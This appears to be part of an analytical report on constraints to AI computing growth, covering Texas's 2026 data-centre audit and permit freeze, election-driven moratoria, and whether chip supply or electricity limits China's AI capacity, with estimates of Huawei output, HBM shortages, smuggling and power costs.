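On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to connect to Texas's main grid, which ERCOT operates. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, and any that failed to comply would be denied a connection, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 GW, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of them came from data centres. Most of that will never be built, but BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up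 to $15 billion, according to Sonal Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

The August order covered grid connections, so developers could still hope to generate their own power. On 21 September, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to "issue no permits sought by data center projects" until the audit and a separate review of water use were complete, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. The commission's permits cover air pollution from gas plants and diesel generators, and rainwater runoff from building sites. Without them, a developer could neither run an on-site gas plant nor start clearing a large site. The advocacy group Public Citizen found at least six runoff permits that the commission had approved after the order, and the commission said it had suspended them, as Foxhall (2026)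 reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*.

The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the commission had resumed its reviews by 17 November. But Abbott had lost the election two weeks earlier to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislature meets from January to May 2027. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that a freeze starting in September would last about eight months if it ran to the end of that session, and close to a year if it continued until new laws took effect. A renewed freeze of that length would add considerably to Epoch's "months", and Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028.

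Texas is the largest example of wider opposition to data centres. On 3 November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports, and a summer survey found 61% of adults opposed to new ones in their area. Residents have reason to worry about their bills. Cornell University researchers studied four grids and found that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs their growth caused in 2025. They also estimated that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. In the models, expensive power is a minor problem because AI companies can afford it, but households on the same grid can't afford it.

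Estimates of how much planned construction is at risk vary. The analytics firm Orennia counts 191 GW of planned capacity facing new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The data company Cleanview counts 158.6 GW in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*). That is 41% of all planned capacity, so the total is about 387 GW, more than three-quarters of the country's average electricity output. Developers were never going to build all of it on schedule. The 56.7 GW already under construction is less exposed, since the promised pauses apply to new projects.

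Barkin and colleagues estimate that about 30 GW of the data centre capacity due in 2028 is in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause, and not all of those candidates won. Earlier local limits covered areas with roughly 20 GW of projects, but SemiAnalysis estimated in September that only 1.5 GW faced delay, because most projects either were already protected or did not need the blocked approval until later. State-wide freezes are harder to avoid, especially when they cover air permits for on-site gas power. But even if the whole 30 GW were delayed beyond 2028, about 32 GW would still be due that year, nearly as much as the leading states expect to open in 2027.

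The elections could also make demand response more common. New leaders in the PJM region campaigned on affordable energy and limits on data centres, and will now help write the rules for when data centres must cut their consumption (Allsup, 2026, *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM*). Technology companies resisted such rules when PJM proposed them, but may accept them if the alternative is a moratorium.

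## Whether chips or electricity limit China's AI computing

China can power far more AI chips than it can obtain. By recent estimates, it has about a ninth of America's AI computing capacity, although it generates more than twice as much electricity.

### How much computing each country has

Researchers usually compare AI computing in H100-equivalents, which they get by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by an H100's. In 2026 two analysts estimated China's total for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and compared results only afterwards. One added up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented from Western clouds, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI workloads require and reached 2.8 million. The second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement is less reassuring than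 it looks.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China at 9 to 1. The gap has probably widened. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. It expected little change through 2027, but five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their share of the world's AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

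The difference in data centre capacity is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW in China and 56 GW in the US, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Chinese data centres must therefore hold fewer or weaker AI chips per gigawatt than US ones.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling units visible in satellite images that Huawei's four buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, have 286 megawatts of IT power. It then uses Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips are probably inside. It estimates that the three working buildings hold about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is therefore one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee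 has 14 times as much computing capacity. If the working buildings have three-quarters of the power, Horinger has about 2,650 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs 1,400 watts including cooling.

### Why China cannot make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's output lower, at 1–2% of American production, according to June testimony from the Hudson Institute.

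The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that supply to run out this year. Few of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese HBM.

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
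| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is so scarce that Huawei designed the 950PR chip to work without it. The 950PR handles the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Writing the answer moves much more data in and out of memory, so Huawei saves its HBM for the chips used for that stage.

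SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This assumes Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM that year. If other Chinese designers used the rest equally well, the national total would be about 1.5 million.

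China also lacks the best machines for lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

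Patel is confident that China will make the older type of machine without foreign parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, while ASML already makes hundreds. He expects China to have working EUV machines by then too, but not to mass-produce them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV machines to mass production.

Memory became the tighter limit on Huawei's AI chip production after SMIC expanded. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity that it would no longer limit Huawei. Epoch expects that by 2028 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be less scarce and the lower performance of each chip will matter more. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

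### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Foreign chips fill much of the shortfall. Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing. Trade records suggest that Malaysia is one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

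Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews reported in October that the South China Morning Post put the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing China has now. These chips run on electricity from the countries they are in, so China's surplus doesn't help power them.

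Nvidia can legally sell some chips to China again because Washington lifted its restrictions on the H200, an improved H100. Beijing did not approve imports at first, which prolonged China's chip shortage. Chinese officials told labs to use domestic chips for inference while they considered allowing H200s for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) reports that shipments started in August 2026 but warns that new tensions could stop them.

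In November the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, expects this to widen the American lead in models from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the gap could be nine months. Earlier controls were widely evaded, so the effect depends heavily on enforcement.

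### Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips. According to SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures, the CloudMatrix does 1.7 times as much computing as the NVL72 but uses 3.9 times as much power, so it needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work.

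Cheap electricity offsets part of this. A Weijin Research analysis, published in translation in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* (Ma, 2025), put subsidised power for data centres with domestic chips in the national computing hubs at under 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 5.6 cents. American industry paid 9.1 cents on average.

Weijin gives 0.81 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for Nvidia's GB200 and 1.87 for Huawei's CloudMatrix. At those rates, a job of 10²¹ operations takes 225 kilowatt-hours on the GB200 and 519 on the CloudMatrix. The electricity costs about $20 in the US and $29 in China, so the Chinese user pays around 40% more. For the Chinese user to pay no more, China's price would have to fall below four cents per kilowatt-hour.

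Many Chinese data centres don't get the subsidised price. Weijin also says that a large cloud company pays 8–9 billion yuan a year to power a 1 GW data centre. Even at full load all year, that is 0.9 to 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than double the subsidised rate. Electricity for cooling may explain part of the difference if the 1 GW covers only the IT equipment.

Chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which does 6.75 times as many low-precision operations per second. If a B300 draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the system's power, a 950DT might draw 1.46 kilowatts, because each Ascend chip in the CloudMatrix draws 73% as much as each chip in the GB200 system. The table compares the same amount of peak computing over five years of constant use.

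| | One B300 in the US | 6.75 Ascend 950DTs in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $40,000 | $135,000 |
| Power | 2 kW | 9.9 kW |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 9.1 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Electricity over five years | $8,000 | $24,200 |
| Total | $48,000 | $159,200 |

At the American price, electricity for the Ascends would cost about $39,300, so China's cheaper power saves about $15,000, but the Chinese buyer still pays $95,000 more for chips. Even with free electricity, the Chinese total would be nearly three times the American total.

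Huawei's chips do better on work that depends on memory speed, such as generating answers. Two 950DTs can read data as fast as one B300, and on Epoch's prices they together cost the same. Their electricity over five years would cost about $7,200 in China, slightly less than the B300's in the US. China's cheaper power can therefore fully offset their lower efficiency, at least on paper. But Nvidia's better software would probably widen the efficiency gap in practice, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs this year, whatever electricity costs.

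To match Nvidia's 2026 output with chips half as fast as an H100, Huawei would have to make 46 million of them. They would draw about 67 GW, roughly a fifth of China's current spare capacity. China could supply that power, but Huawei is making only 1.5 million chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips and is due by the end of 2026. All of this year's 950DT chips would fill only 39 of these systems. The Atlas 960, due a year later, connects 15,488 chips. Larger groups help only if software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips, because Huawei's network cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed link.

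Huawei did not disclose the energy efficiency of either system when it announced them, according to Weijin. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation. If that holds in use, Huawei would need a similar improvement to keep the efficiency gap from growing. More efficient chips also ease the power shortage for American companies.

### Chinese views of the shortage

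In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Li (2026) argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on American AI. Li acknowledges that the US has advantages in high-end chips and frontier models, but says China can extend its reach with cheaper power and faster construction.

Li's main example is the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou that began running in the summer of 2026. If it did only inference, it could reportedly meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At that rate, one to two million such chips could serve the whole country, which suggests that domestic chips could cover a large share of today's everyday use. But demand is growing fast. According to Weijin, ByteDance's daily token use nearly doubled between May and September 2025.

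Chinese companies' experience suggests that chips are the limit. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because the company had difficulty getting AI chips. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that it takes about four Ascends to replace one Nvidia Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates a ratio of 4.5 to 5.1 for the newest Ascends, which is slightly worse for Huawei than Liang's estimate.

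Ma thinks China has solved its domestic power problem for now but struggles to turn electricity into computing. She cites a Macquarie estimate that Chinese AI will need only 1–5% as much power by 2030 as China added in the previous five years, compared with 50–70% for the US. Ma is right about the surplus, but China also has too few chips. Companies could make up for inefficiency by using the surplus to run more of Huawei's Ascend chips, but they can't get enough of them.

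### Empty data centres and smaller budgets

Some Chinese data centres are mostly unused while AI companies look for more capacity. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reported in late 2025 that some were using as little as 20%. Many new sites in western China had connections to eastern users too slow for services that must respond immediately, though training AI models can tolerate the distance much better.

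Many older data centers are also unsuitable for AI servers, which can draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the Chinese industry grew by renting space to many small customers, which left it with both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. Cottier and Bye left out a whole group of buildings at Horinger because the buildings had too little cooling for powerful chips.

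Empty buildings are therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage. China can also build new data centres quickly, often finishing a 100-megawatt one in under a year. Everlyn and colleagues acknowledge that export controls restrict the supply of chips, but find that companies are still building and filling AI data centres very fast.

Chinese companies also have less to spend. The research firm Bernstein forecast that they would put $147 billion into AI in 2027, Reuters reported, less than Amazon's expected capital spending alone. That forecast now looks low, because in September 2026 Rhodium Group expected Chinese spending of $139 billion in 2026, against about $800 billion in the US, and $193 billion in 2027. A shortage of cash holds spending down, as does the shortage of chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more than they took in during the first half of 2026. Even with unlimited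 access to Nvidia's chips, China could not soon afford as many as American companies buy.

### When electricity could become decisive

Patel thinks the outcome depends on how soon AI pays off. In March 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 GW each by the end of 2027, and saw no Chinese lab growing nearly as fast. If AI earns high returns soon, American companies can reinvest them in computing and pull further ahead. If returns disappoint, the US will have overspent while China builds its own complete chip industry. Patel sees no reason why China could not largely catch up if powerful AI takes until about 2035, a date his interviewer proposed, but he warned that forecasts so far ahead have very wide margins of error.

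AI Futures Project reached a similar view in 2025. It expected the decisive period to come in 2027–28, when the US would still have far more chips and could find enough power for them. If it came in the 2030s instead, China would be in a strong position. Strict enforcement of export controls could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

Electricity would decide the contest only if China got many more chips while the US remained short of power. China could get them fastest if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell it far more. Making them in Chinese factories would take longer. In Epoch's optimistic case, China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's 2,650 watts each, 18 million would need about 48 GW. China's present surplus could support additions of that size every year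 for more than six years. But SemiAnalysis expects the US to open 62 GW of data centres in 2028, and American chips do more computing per watt. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

Qingyuan Lin of Bernstein is more optimistic about Chinese chip supply. He told Reuters that by 2028 China would make more of the less powerful inference chips than it needs, although the best training chips would remain scarce. Epoch's later analysis suggests such a surplus is unlikely unless demand is weak or chips without HBM prove good enough. If Lin is right, Chinese companies could use cheap power to offer inference at low prices well before China can match the US in training.
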